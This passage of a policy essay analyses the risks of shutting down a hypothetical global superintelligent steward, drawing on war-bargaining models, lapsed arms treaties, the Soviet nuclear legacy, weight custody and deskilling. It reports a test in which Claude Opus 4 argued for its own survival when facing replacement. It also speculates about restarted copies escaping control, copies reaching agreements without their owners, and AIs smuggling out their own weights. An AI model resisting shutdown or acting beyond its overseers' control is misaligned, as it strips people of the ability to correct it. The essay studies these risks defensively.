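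Powell shows that the other kinds of commitment problem Fearon identified work in much the same way. A first-strike advantage shifts power because a state that negotiates gives the other side a chance to attack first. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being struck first lowers it by f, peace between patient states breaks down when 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of what is at stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, peace breaks down once f exceeds 12.5 percentage points.

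A concession can also change the balance of power. In Fearon's model, small concessions that shift it gradually don't lead to war. But if giving up a single item, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance abruptly, the state that holds it may fight to keep it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. It gives the first country to build one a chance of over 50 percent of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A country with that advantage could break its earlier promises because no other country could punish it. Rivals might therefore prefer an early war, even if the leading country meant to share the benefits. Fearon's problem of hidden strength also arises, because satellites can show rivals how much data-centre capacity a country has but not which algorithms it is running there.

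Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself, and notes that even the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary weapons, but after a steward is dissolved, states would have no experience of living with superintelligence under their own control.

### Collapsing empires and disarmed powers

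These models treat states as calm and well informed. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, studied the collapse of empires, which is messier and in some ways closer to the dissolution of a steward. Groups that the empire used to police suddenly have to protect themselves. They face a security dilemma, in which each side arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and everyone ends up less safe.

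Posen argues that the dilemma is worst when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones and attacking works better than defending. Collapsing empires tend to produce both conditions. New states also organise themselves at different speeds and inherit unequal shares of the old army, so one of them may be ahead for a year or two and have good reason to settle its disputes before the others catch up.

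Yugoslavia had most of these problems. Serbs outnumbered Croats by about two to one, and by October 1990 the Yugoslav army had begun impounding the heavy weapons that Croatia kept for its own defence. Serbia therefore had a large military advantage, but Croatia was slightly richer and likely to gain foreign allies, so the advantage looked temporary. Many Serbs lived in scattered parts of Croatia where only a rapid offensive could protect them. Both peoples also remembered massacres from the Second World War.

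Russia and Ukraine seemed less likely to go to war. Most of the Russians in Ukraine lived near the border or the coast, the two countries had no history of large-scale fighting, and Russia, with three times Ukraine's population, had no reason to rush into an attack. Nuclear weapons on both territories also made an attack very risky. Posen warned that if Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, as it had promised to, Russia would be stronger and Ukraine more nationalistic, which could be dangerous. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. These events fit Posen's warning, but they began 18 years after the warheads left and may have had many other causes.

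Some of this applies to AI. A data centre used to defend a country's computer networks can also be used to attack another country's, so an outsider would find it very hard to tell a defensive AI project from an offensive one. A state that gets its research teams working a month before its neighbours has a brief advantage like Serbia's. But many of the groups Posen studied had to build governments after an empire collapsed, and some lived in the same districts as their enemies. States under a steward could keep their borders, police and tax offices. If they do, the fear after a dissolution should be less intense than in Yugoslavia and more focused on AI.

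The economist Thomas Schelling raised a similar worry about nuclear disarmament, which would eliminate the weapons but leave rivals who know how to rebuild them. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argues that abolition would leave perhaps a dozen countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding and prepared targets in one another's nuclear facilities. In any serious crisis, each would assume that the others were about to rearm, and whoever got the first few weapons could use them to stop everyone else.

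The argument depends on what it means to have a weapon. Schelling suggests that Switzerland doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. A disarmed country is best judged by how many weapons it could make, and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two bombs, whereas India in 2009 might have needed a few weeks or less. Schelling adds that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment, and that a responsible government would make sure it had some.

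A state without a superintelligence would have a similar schedule, perhaps weeks long for a large state in the hypothetical case and months long for a small one. A saved model is also much easier to hide than plutonium because it gives off no radiation.

Schelling mentions a few ways a disarmed world could be calmer. Former nuclear powers could deter rearmament by making it known that they would respond in kind at once. In a crisis, they might even agree to rebuild small arsenals together under the inspections already in place for disarmament. A deeper objection is that governments able to agree on abolition would no longer be the suspicious rivals of 2009, because they would have needed years of successful cooperation to get that far. This objection is weaker for a steward, which can impose disarmament on states that still hate each other.

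### When restraint is the best reply

Everything so far assumes that states want to win the race, or at least can't bear to lose it. If they believe the race will probably end in disaster, they may prefer to stay out of it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals deciding whether to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that even the winner should dislike the race, because a rival might start a war to prevent defeat, the winner might lose control of its AI, and whoever controlled the AI inside the winning country could overthrow its government.

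In their example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. If the other state will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9. States therefore wouldn't need much trust or perfect inspections. Fearon also thought that two states in this situation should easily be able to talk their way to the better outcome if coordination were really the only problem.

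The required confidence is low mainly because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would have to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back. More states would also make trust harder. Suppose that each of the twelve states in the invented case thinks any other state is 80 percent likely to hold back, independently of the rest, and that a single racer would spoil restraint for everyone. The chance that all eleven others hold back is 0.8¹¹, or about 9 percent. That is just under the 1/9 required with the original payoffs, so all twelve would race.

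Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state could choose to race despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, it would build the AI. It would not build it if it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 percent. The decision depends on what each country believes about the other as well as on how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

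*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to seem before restraint makes sense. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A win carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and no risk if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, so the winner takes everything when W is 1. A catastrophe costs both states C. The last variable, σ, is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

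For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a mutual pause gives each a 50 percent chance of eventually winning safely. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 percent but risks a catastrophe. Its payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. Above that value, each state does best to hold back if the other does. But until C reaches 8.9, each also does best to race if the other races. Between those two values, both a pause and a race are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other.

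The table applies the same formulas to evenly matched states under other assumptions.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Winner's advantage (W) | A mutual pause is stable when C is above | A mutual race is stable when C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A value of 2.2 for C is easy to meet. It means a state thinks a catastrophe would leave it a little over twice as far below defeat as victory would leave it above. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would choose a much larger number, so a pause already in place could easily hold. Getting out of a race is harder. A state that isn't sure the race can be won has less reason to run it, but a steward's existence shows that superintelligence is possible. States that have just lived under one would therefore belong near the top row, where a mutual race is stable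 unless they think a catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as victory would be good.

When the risk of racing rises from 15 to 50 percent, a mutual pause is stable for any positive C, but a mutual race also stays stable up to a C of about 73. The model assumes that giving up more safety gains a state more speed, so pausing alone becomes almost hopeless.

If one state would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6 it pauses whatever the weaker state does, while the weaker state races. The stronger state has little reason to take risks because it is likely to win safely, but the weaker state is unlikely to win without them. A small state in the invented case might also race.

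The argument for restraint therefore depends on leaders believing that racing is dangerous and a more careful approach much safer, that a catastrophe would be clearly worse than defeat, and that their rivals agree and will act accordingly. Roussel and colleagues see signs that the first two beliefs are spreading, such as a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. Their model has only two players and one round, and they expect restraint to be harder to sustain with more players.

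People's views on superintelligence after a dissolution would probably depend on why they dissolved the steward. A population that switched off its steward in terror would strongly oppose building another superintelligence. But people might switch off a steward that had served them well for decades because they had grown confident they could manage without it. They would never have seen an AI catastrophe, so they might not worry enough about causing one.

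### Three sets of arms limits that ended

If the pessimists are right, states should quickly build more weapons when an arms limit ends than they would have if it had continued. The optimists' view implies that rivals who fear the weapons will often keep to the old limits without being forced to.

Treaties don't end at random, which is one problem with using the historical record. Finke found that none of eight major agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, stated criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. A country that leaves usually already wants to build something the treaty restricts, so a rivalry probably preceded the lapse. A steward might be dissolved without any such country pushing for it.

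The naval treaties are the clearest case of a build-up. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and fixed the relative size of the major fleets. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The London treaty of 1930 extended a ban on starting new battleships. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in December 1934, so the limits expired at the end of 1936. Britain started building two battleships on 1 January 1937, and the United States and Japan each started one that autumn. Japan's was the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was almost twice the old limit.

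The timing shows that the limits had been restraining construction, but the rivalry began before they lapsed and destroyed the treaty. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and its designers were working on the *Yamato* while the treaty was still in force. The American Congress voted in early 1934, before Japan gave notice of withdrawal, to build the fleet up to the treaty maximum. The lapse then determined when the new ships were laid down and how large they could be.

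Restraint faded gradually. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936 that kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. They raised it to 45,000 tons in 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building. Japan's secrecy did as much damage as its new ships, because a battleship took about four years to complete and rivals had time to respond. After a steward is dissolved, a state might have only weeks to respond to a secret AI project.

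The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gives more support to the optimists. This 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union tightly restricted defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that each side would feel safer if neither could block the other's retaliation. The United States gave notice in December 2001, mainly because it wanted protection against countries such as North Korea, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The first American interceptors were in place in Alaska two years later. By 2017 there were 44 in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, though it had allowed them only at one site and never for the defence of the whole country.

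Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. Yet the two countries had signed an agreement a month earlier to cut their deployed warheads, and they agreed to further cuts in 2010. Schelling saw no sign in 2009 of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers. It was 2018 before President Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered torpedo, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. The glider entered service in 2019, 17 years after the withdrawal.

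Putin's explanation is probably partly true, because a country that fears missile defences has a reason to build weapons that can evade them. But Soviet engineers had worked on gliders in the 1980s, and Russia's relations with the West had become far worse by 2018 for many other reasons. The lapse did contribute to a build-up, but a slow and limited one. Russia did not need to hurry because it still had well over a thousand warheads, far more than 44 interceptors could stop. After a steward is dissolved, a state that falls behind in AI would have no comparable reserve unless its nuclear weapons still deterred a superintelligent opponent.

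New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Ten months is too short to judge the effect, because a new missile or submarine takes many years to develop. Any new types the two countries field in 2026 result from decisions made while the treaty was in force. If they build more in the 2030s, it will be hard to tell how much was due to the lapse and how much to the war in Ukraine or the growth of China's arsenal, which the treaty never covered.

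Many American land-based missiles carry one warhead but have room for more, and both the United States and Russia have spare warheads in storage. This unused capacity resembles the overhang that an AI ban could leave. Both countries can load spare warheads onto existing missiles long before any new missile is ready, so the first sign of a race would be warheads leaving storage. That makes inspections especially valuable, but New START's inspections ended well before its limits did. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would respect the caps. So for the treaty's last three years, each side had to judge the other's warhead numbers mainly from satellites and spies.

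## The struggle over what the steward leaves behind

A dissolved steward would leave behind machines, secrets and probably a copy of itself. For a state that wants to win a new AI race, taking these could be quicker than starting again from an old model. Nobody has ever had to divide up what a superintelligence left. The closest well-recorded case is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left nuclear warheads in four countries and laboratories full of dangerous germs. AI companies provide a little more evidence, because they have to decide what to do with the models they retire.

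### What there is to seize

The table lists what a steward with a robot workforce would probably leave.

| What remains | Who could most easily seize it | What it would give them | Copying, guarding and destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The state they stand in | Compute to train or run AI | Nobody can copy them; troops can guard them and bombs can destroy them |
| Chip factories | The state they stand in | More compute, after a delay | Slow to rebuild and easy to wreck |
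| Robots | Whoever controls their software | Labour, and perhaps an army | They can build more robots, and are too scattered to guard or destroy easily |
| Monitoring network | Its operators | A view of everyone else's AI projects | Records are easy to copy; sensors are easy to break |
| Access keys | Insiders and hackers | Command of whatever the keys unlock | Easy to copy, but new locks make old keys useless |
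| The steward's weights | Insiders, hackers, or soldiers who capture the right building | A superintelligence, for anyone with enough compute | Easy to copy; hard to guard for long; almost impossible to be sure of destroying |
| Research archive | Insiders and hackers | AI techniques, safety research and designs for forbidden weapons | As for the weights, and people also remember some of it |

Most of the physical items go to whoever is closest to them. In the invented case, a large state that overran five small neighbours would increase its share of the world's compute from 30 percent to half. Chip factories and robots matter because they replace what a war destroys. Forethought points out that robots could quickly build factories, which would quickly supply new data centres, so bombing only a rival's data centres would delay it only briefly. Owners would fight hard to keep all these assets.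 The chip company Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its products, and Davidson expects far greater resistance to destroying most of the physical economy.

Control of the access keys could matter more than control of the chips themselves. Under Plan A, each side's chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. A steward could plausibly control the world's chips in the same way. Whoever took the keys when the steward was dissolved could then switch off everyone else's data centres, and if nobody took them, every data centre might stop. States that saw this coming would have a reason to disable the mechanism in secret while the steward was still running.

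The monitoring network is most valuable to a state that controls it alone. That state could watch every rival's training runs and delete the records of its own. It could also use the network to spy on its own citizens, which is a good reason not to leave it running under whichever government hosts the control room.

### Why one hidden copy is enough

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A steward might be a thousand times larger, but it would still fit in a single data-centre rack.

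Destroying 99 out of 100 copies of the steward's weights takes nothing from whoever holds the last one, whereas a state that loses 99 percent of its data centres to an enemy has 1 percent of its compute left and a long wait for more. If inspectors have a 99 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they miss at least one of n copies with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for ten copies and 63 percent for a hundred, and probably nobody except the steward would know how many copies there are.

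Destroying the hardware can also come too late. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a state that breaks an AI agreement keeps sending its model weights and algorithms elsewhere, so it still has a decisive head start in the race to rebuild after its rivals bomb its data centres.

A stolen copy needs chips to run on, so control of data centres still matters after a copy goes missing. A criminal gang with a few hundred chips might get a very slow superintelligence or none at all, whereas either large state in the invented case could run one easily.

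Living germs are the closest older parallel to a steward's weights. In *Pathogen Proliferation*, the biosecurity researcher Vogel compared the Soviet Union's germ collections with its nuclear materials. Germs give off no detectable radiation, and a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so the amount a thief takes hardly matters. Vogel found that samples in American, British and Russian laboratories alike become very hard to track once they leave the main collection for everyday research. The same difficulty would arise whenever researchers took the weights out to study them.

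### The warheads the Soviet Union left

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to a government compound in Crimea and took away the "nuclear suitcase" he would need to authorise a launch. The coup failed within days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) traces what happened to its nuclear weapons, which a Harvard group put at 27,000 that November. Most were in Russia. The table gives estimates for the other three countries that held them, from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Strategic warheads could reach the United States, and tactical ones were for the battlefield.

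| Country | Strategic warheads in 1991 | Tactical warheads in 1991 | Last warhead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | 2,275 | mid-1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | uncertain | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 100 | 725 | November 1996 |

Even these numbers are uncertain. Budjeryn and colleagues put the number of tactical warheads at about 2,600 in Ukraine and over 1,000 in Belarus. The Soviet military had also left a nuclear device in a Kazakh test tunnel, where it stayed until a Russian and Kazakh team removed it in 1995.

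On the evening he resigned, Gorbachev passed the nuclear suitcase to Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president. Five days later, the former Soviet republics signed the Minsk Agreement, which put Russia in charge of the nuclear weapons and let the other three governments with warheads on their territory veto their use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. Those three governments could not fire the warheads themselves because Moscow kept the launch codes. The joint command that was supposed to oversee the arrangement lasted until June 1993, when its commander resigned and its members disbanded it.

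Ukraine, which held the weapons but not the codes, declared "administrative control" of them in June 1992 and claimed to own the warheads in 1993. Russian officers told Time that the Ukrainians were trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year. *Ukraine's nukeless fate*, an opinion piece in Euromaidan Press, cites Western analysts who estimated 12 to 18 months. It also cites a 1993 poll in which 45 percent of Ukrainians wanted their country to be a nuclear power and 35 percent wanted it to disarm.

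Guest (2022), in *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained*, thinks Ukraine was unlikely to have gained independent control of the weapons. It had no facilities for maintaining warheads, and the ones it held were already eight years into a permitted life of twelve. Mariana Budjeryn, interviewed in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), thinks Ukraine could have taken control with some effort. But its long-range missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them poor weapons against a neighbour, so the arsenal was much more useful to Ukraine as something to trade.

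The trading took two and a half years. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear powers, as states without nuclear weapons. In November 1993, Ukraine's parliament offered to dismantle just 42 percent of the warheads. Two months later, Ukraine agreed with the United States and Russia to send all the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would send back some of their uranium as fuel for power stations and write off part of Ukraine's energy debt, and the United States would pay at least $175 million towards dismantling. Budjeryn thinks Ukraine cared just as much about the implied admission that it owned the warheads.

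Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. These promises mostly repeated older ones, and the memorandum set no penalty for breaking them. The only new element was an agreement to consult if a problem arose. The other signatories met in Paris in March 2014, as Russian troops were taking over Crimea, but Russia's foreign minister didn't attend, although he was in the city.

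### Paying for the clean-up

American money made much of this possible. The Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who proposed it, began in late 1991 with permission to spend $400 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, Congress had authorised just under $9 billion for it by 2012 and over $13 billion for all such work across three departments.

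American officials spent little in the first year because they had to negotiate a legal agreement with each country, and neither side trusted the other. Later, the Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead stores. Russia's defence ministry insisted on installing it without American help, then made little progress.

The results were still impressive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reports that 7,616 of 13,300 warheads had been deactivated and 926 intercontinental missiles destroyed by May 2013. Some of the work was quick. In November 1994, two American cargo planes flew 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, which received about $20 million and other help in return.

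The knowledge in scientists' heads was harder to remove. In February 1992, the managers of one Russian nuclear weapons laboratory told the American secretary of state that their average employee earned $15 a month. To keep weapons scientists from working for other governments, the United States and its partners set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that paid them to do peaceful research. Congress had appropriated $227 million for the two centres by 2001, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by its audit office, the GAO. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the wider programme provided civilian work for over 22,000 former weapons scientists.

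Headcounts like that need some caution. The Energy Department said a separate programme had reached over 16,770 scientists, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reports that more than half of the roughly 6,450 people the auditors checked did not claim any weapons experience. Still, the feared disaster doesn't seem to have happened. Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) found that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The grants may have helped, as may patriotism or a reluctance to move to Iran.

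The biological programme went worse. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning germ weapons, then secretly built the world's largest programme. By the late 1980s, it employed 60,000 people at about 50 institutes, many disguised as civilian drug research centres. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) cites an estimate that 5,000 senior scientists could still pose a serious risk and that another 10,000 people had useful skills. American grants had reached about 2,200 people, including about 745 senior scientists.

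Officials gained some access to more than 30 civilian institutes, but Russia refused to let them into at least four military ones. The auditors worried that the grants might keep old weapons teams together and maintain their skills, and that nothing could stop a scientist from taking the results to a closed military institute. The United States dismantled the world's largest anthrax factory, in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's full cooperation, but no inspection could rule out that someone in the programme had kept a sample.

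### Why the warheads were easier

Russia was the obvious state to receive the Soviet warheads. Only Russia had the factories to design, make and maintain them, and the United States insisted on a single nuclear successor. Russia already had many thousands, so a few thousand more hardly changed the balance. The steward's weights have no obvious recipient, because giving them to one state might let it rule all the others, which is what they would most want to prevent.

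The clean-up also had a rich sponsor that wasn't competing for the warheads. After a worldwide steward is dissolved, any government able to pay for a clean-up might also try to steal what the steward left behind. Governments could pool their money, but each would want its own staff present during the work.

Removing the warheads took nearly five years. The countries had that long to negotiate because the warheads were unusable without the codes and would soon have worn out without Russian maintenance. A model's weights don't wear out. Encryption could delay a thief, as the codes delayed Ukraine, but only if the thief has no unencrypted copy. Officials could also count warheads as they were loaded onto a train, but sending a file to a vault doesn't show that the sender has deleted it.

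One condition that helped Ukraine disarm, public hostility to the technology, could also be present after a steward is dissolved. In 1990, before it was independent, Ukraine promised to become non-nuclear, partly because the Chernobyl disaster had turned its people against everything nuclear. A population that had just switched off a frightening steward might be equally keen to get rid of what was left, but people who had liked their steward would be more tempted to keep a copy in case they needed it.

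### When one faction restarts it

Running the steward's weights is the most dangerous thing anyone could do with them. A faction with the weights and enough chips would not have to rebuild the steward and might have a superintelligence within a day. Powell's reasoning implies that preventing such a large and sudden gain in power could be worth a war. A state that merely suspected its rival of having a copy would therefore be tempted to attack, or to restart a copy of its own.

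If the steward's builders succeeded in making it work for humanity as a whole, an unaltered copy might refuse to serve a group of generals, and might even warn everyone else. The faction could try lying to it, perhaps by inventing an emergency and a world government that had asked for its return, or could retrain it to obey. Retraining might remove the old loyalty without reliably creating a new one, and the faction would then have released a superintelligence that nobody controlled. If people dissolved the original because of a fault, the copy would have the same fault, and probably nobody in the faction would know how to fix it.

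A restarted steward would also begin with fewer resources than the original had. It would run on one faction's data centres, without the worldwide monitoring network or the robots unless the faction had seized those as well. Other states might be able to stop it in the first hours by cutting its power or its connections. After that, they would probably lose, because it would be better at planning than they were. If several factions restarted copies at about the same time, no one can predict the outcome, since identical copies with different orders might fight or might reach an agreement without consulting their owners.

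The faction would most likely call this a restoration. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 announced that they were saving the country from "chaos and anarchy", and there will be plenty of both after a bad dissolution. But those plotters needed soldiers, some of whom went over to Yeltsin, who had publicly denounced the coup. A faction whose robots take orders from its own superintelligence would not need soldiers who might defect.

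### What to do with the weights and the archive

Destroying what the steward leaves behind seems like the obvious answer, since it is so dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines a company that discovers extreme, unsuspected dangers in a model it has already released, such as skill at making biological weapons. Keeping the weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out. A steward would be at least that dangerous from its first day.

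The main weakness of destroying the steward is that nobody can verify that every copy is gone. If eleven of twelve states delete their copies and the twelfth keeps its own, the twelfth has a monopoly on superintelligence. The best time to search for copies is before the shutdown, while the steward can still help find them, but relying on its help means trusting a machine that people have decided to switch off. Destruction also rules out an emergency restart and erases most of the evidence about what went wrong.

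The steward might also object to being dissolved. In fictional tests, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and misbehaved in worrying ways when the testers left it no other option. This behavior was one reason for Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), in which the company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The other reasons were that some users are attached to old models, that researchers can still learn from them, and that the models might have interests of their own.

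A steward that expected to be preserved after shutdown might accept it more readily. Haggstrom objects that people who choose a policy to avoid provoking an AI should never have built it. That is good advice for a company deciding what to release, but it comes too late for people who already live under a steward and want it to shut down without resisting.

Sealed custody means putting the weights in a guarded place and leaving them there. Anthropic's promise is a mild version, in which the maker keeps its own retired models and can bring them back. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, says it goes further than anything he has seen from other laboratories. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments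 for Claude Opus 3*. A steward's weights would be a far more valuable target than those of Claude Opus 3, and their vault would have to withstand national intelligence services. A 2024 report on securing model weights from the research organisation RAND concluded that stopping the most capable states would take years of further investment.

The risk of a leak from a vault also accumulates over time. If the chance is 1 percent a year, it is about 10 percent over a decade and 39 percent over half a century. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline, letting safety researchers study it, and deleting it on a fixed date. That would limit how long the model could be stolen and save much of its scientific value, though every study session would be another opportunity to steal a copy.

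Under joint custody, rivals hold the weights together so that none can use them alone. The standard cryptographic method for this is secret sharing. The custodians encrypt the weights and split the key into twelve pieces, one for each state, so that any seven pieces can rebuild the key and any six reveal nothing. Suppose a thief has a 20 percent chance of getting each piece. The thief would succeed 44 percent of the time if three pieces were enough to rebuild the key, but only 0.4 percent of the time if seven were needed. Requiring all twelve would protect better against theft, but it would let one government block a restart that all the others thought essential.

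Alliances undermine this calculation, because seven friendly states may act as one. The Minsk Agreement is also a discouraging precedent, since its joint command fell apart after 18 months. That mattered little for the warheads because Russia had the codes all along. If the key were split, no single state would have all of it, so the arrangement could survive a quarrel as long as each state kept its own piece safe. But splitting the key protects only the copy in the vault, not any copies made earlier.

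Publishing the weights would end the fear that a rival has a secret copy, because everyone would have one. But it would also let every faction with enough chips restart the steward under its own command, and nobody could reverse it. States that were ahead would resist publication. Davidson worries that the algorithms published under Plan A would help China catch up with the United States and perhaps win if the deal then collapsed. For the weights, publication is clearly the worst of these policies. Joint custody with a fixed deletion date is probably the best, provided the hunt for other copies starts while the steward is still in office.

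There is a strong case for publishing part of the research archive before the shutdown. Its methods for testing AI systems and catching their faults make every later project safer, including a reckless one. Its designs for plagues and forbidden AI should be locked away or destroyed. Much of the archive will be hard to sort, because a paper on why a certain kind of AI is dangerous may also explain how to build it. GAO's auditors had the same trouble with germ research, where the work that produces a vaccine can also help to produce a weapon.

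## Loss of services and of the ability to govern

Even if nobody fights over the power stations a steward leaves behind, someone has to run them immediately, and after a long stewardship there may be few people who can. There is a theory of how this would happen, along with some measurements of people who lose AI help after using it for minutes or months, and the case of Iraq, where an occupying power removed much of the state's leadership in eight days.

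### How people lose the ability to run things

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that voting gives governments a reason to serve their citizens, but that their less visible need for people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices may matter more. A government that treats its citizens badly enough loses revenue, and its soldiers may refuse orders. If AI does this work instead, the state has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as governments that live on oil money can ignore taxpayers.

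Skills start to disappear before AI has fully taken over the work, because people stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment." In the invented case, a student in the steward's second year would be foolish to spend five years learning to control a power grid, so the engineering schools lose their students and close. If careers last 35 years and operators' ages are evenly spread, about 29 percent of the operators are gone after ten years without recruits, and all of them after 35. Those who remain at ten years are also ten years out of practice.

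The work also changes under a steward. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could write and interpret laws that people can't follow without its help. A steward might likewise keep a grid stable by adjusting millions of devices every second, with far fewer spare power stations than human operators would want. Retired operators would then not know how to run the new grid, even if they remembered everything about the old one.

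The theory doesn't fit a steward perfectly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition causes much of the disempowerment, because firms and states that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A steward could suppress much of the competition and stop most of the progress. It could also easily keep people trained if its designers asked it to. But none of the goals Goertzel lists for the AI Nanny requires it to keep humans able to manage without it.

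### What happens to skill when the help stops

In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked through 12 problems with an AI and then tried three more without it. They solved fewer of those three than people who had never had help, and gave up more often. More people had dropped out of the group that never had help, which may have exaggerated the gap. A second experiment addressed this.

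*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Their scores with the AI also overstated what they could do alone. A population's achievements under a steward could similarly overstate what it can do without one.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes in its summary of recent experiments that none of this proves lasting damage. It also describes a high-school mathematics study in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided scores, while a tutor that gave more structured support largely avoided this.

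The best-known evidence about trained professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days but not others.

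The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years of experience on average, carried out both sets. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Allowing for the margin of error, the drop was between 1.6 and 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

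The AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect how much they found. About two-thirds of the drop came from five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The drop among the 14 men was under three points and could be due to chance.

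Doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because using it had made doctors worse at working without it. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

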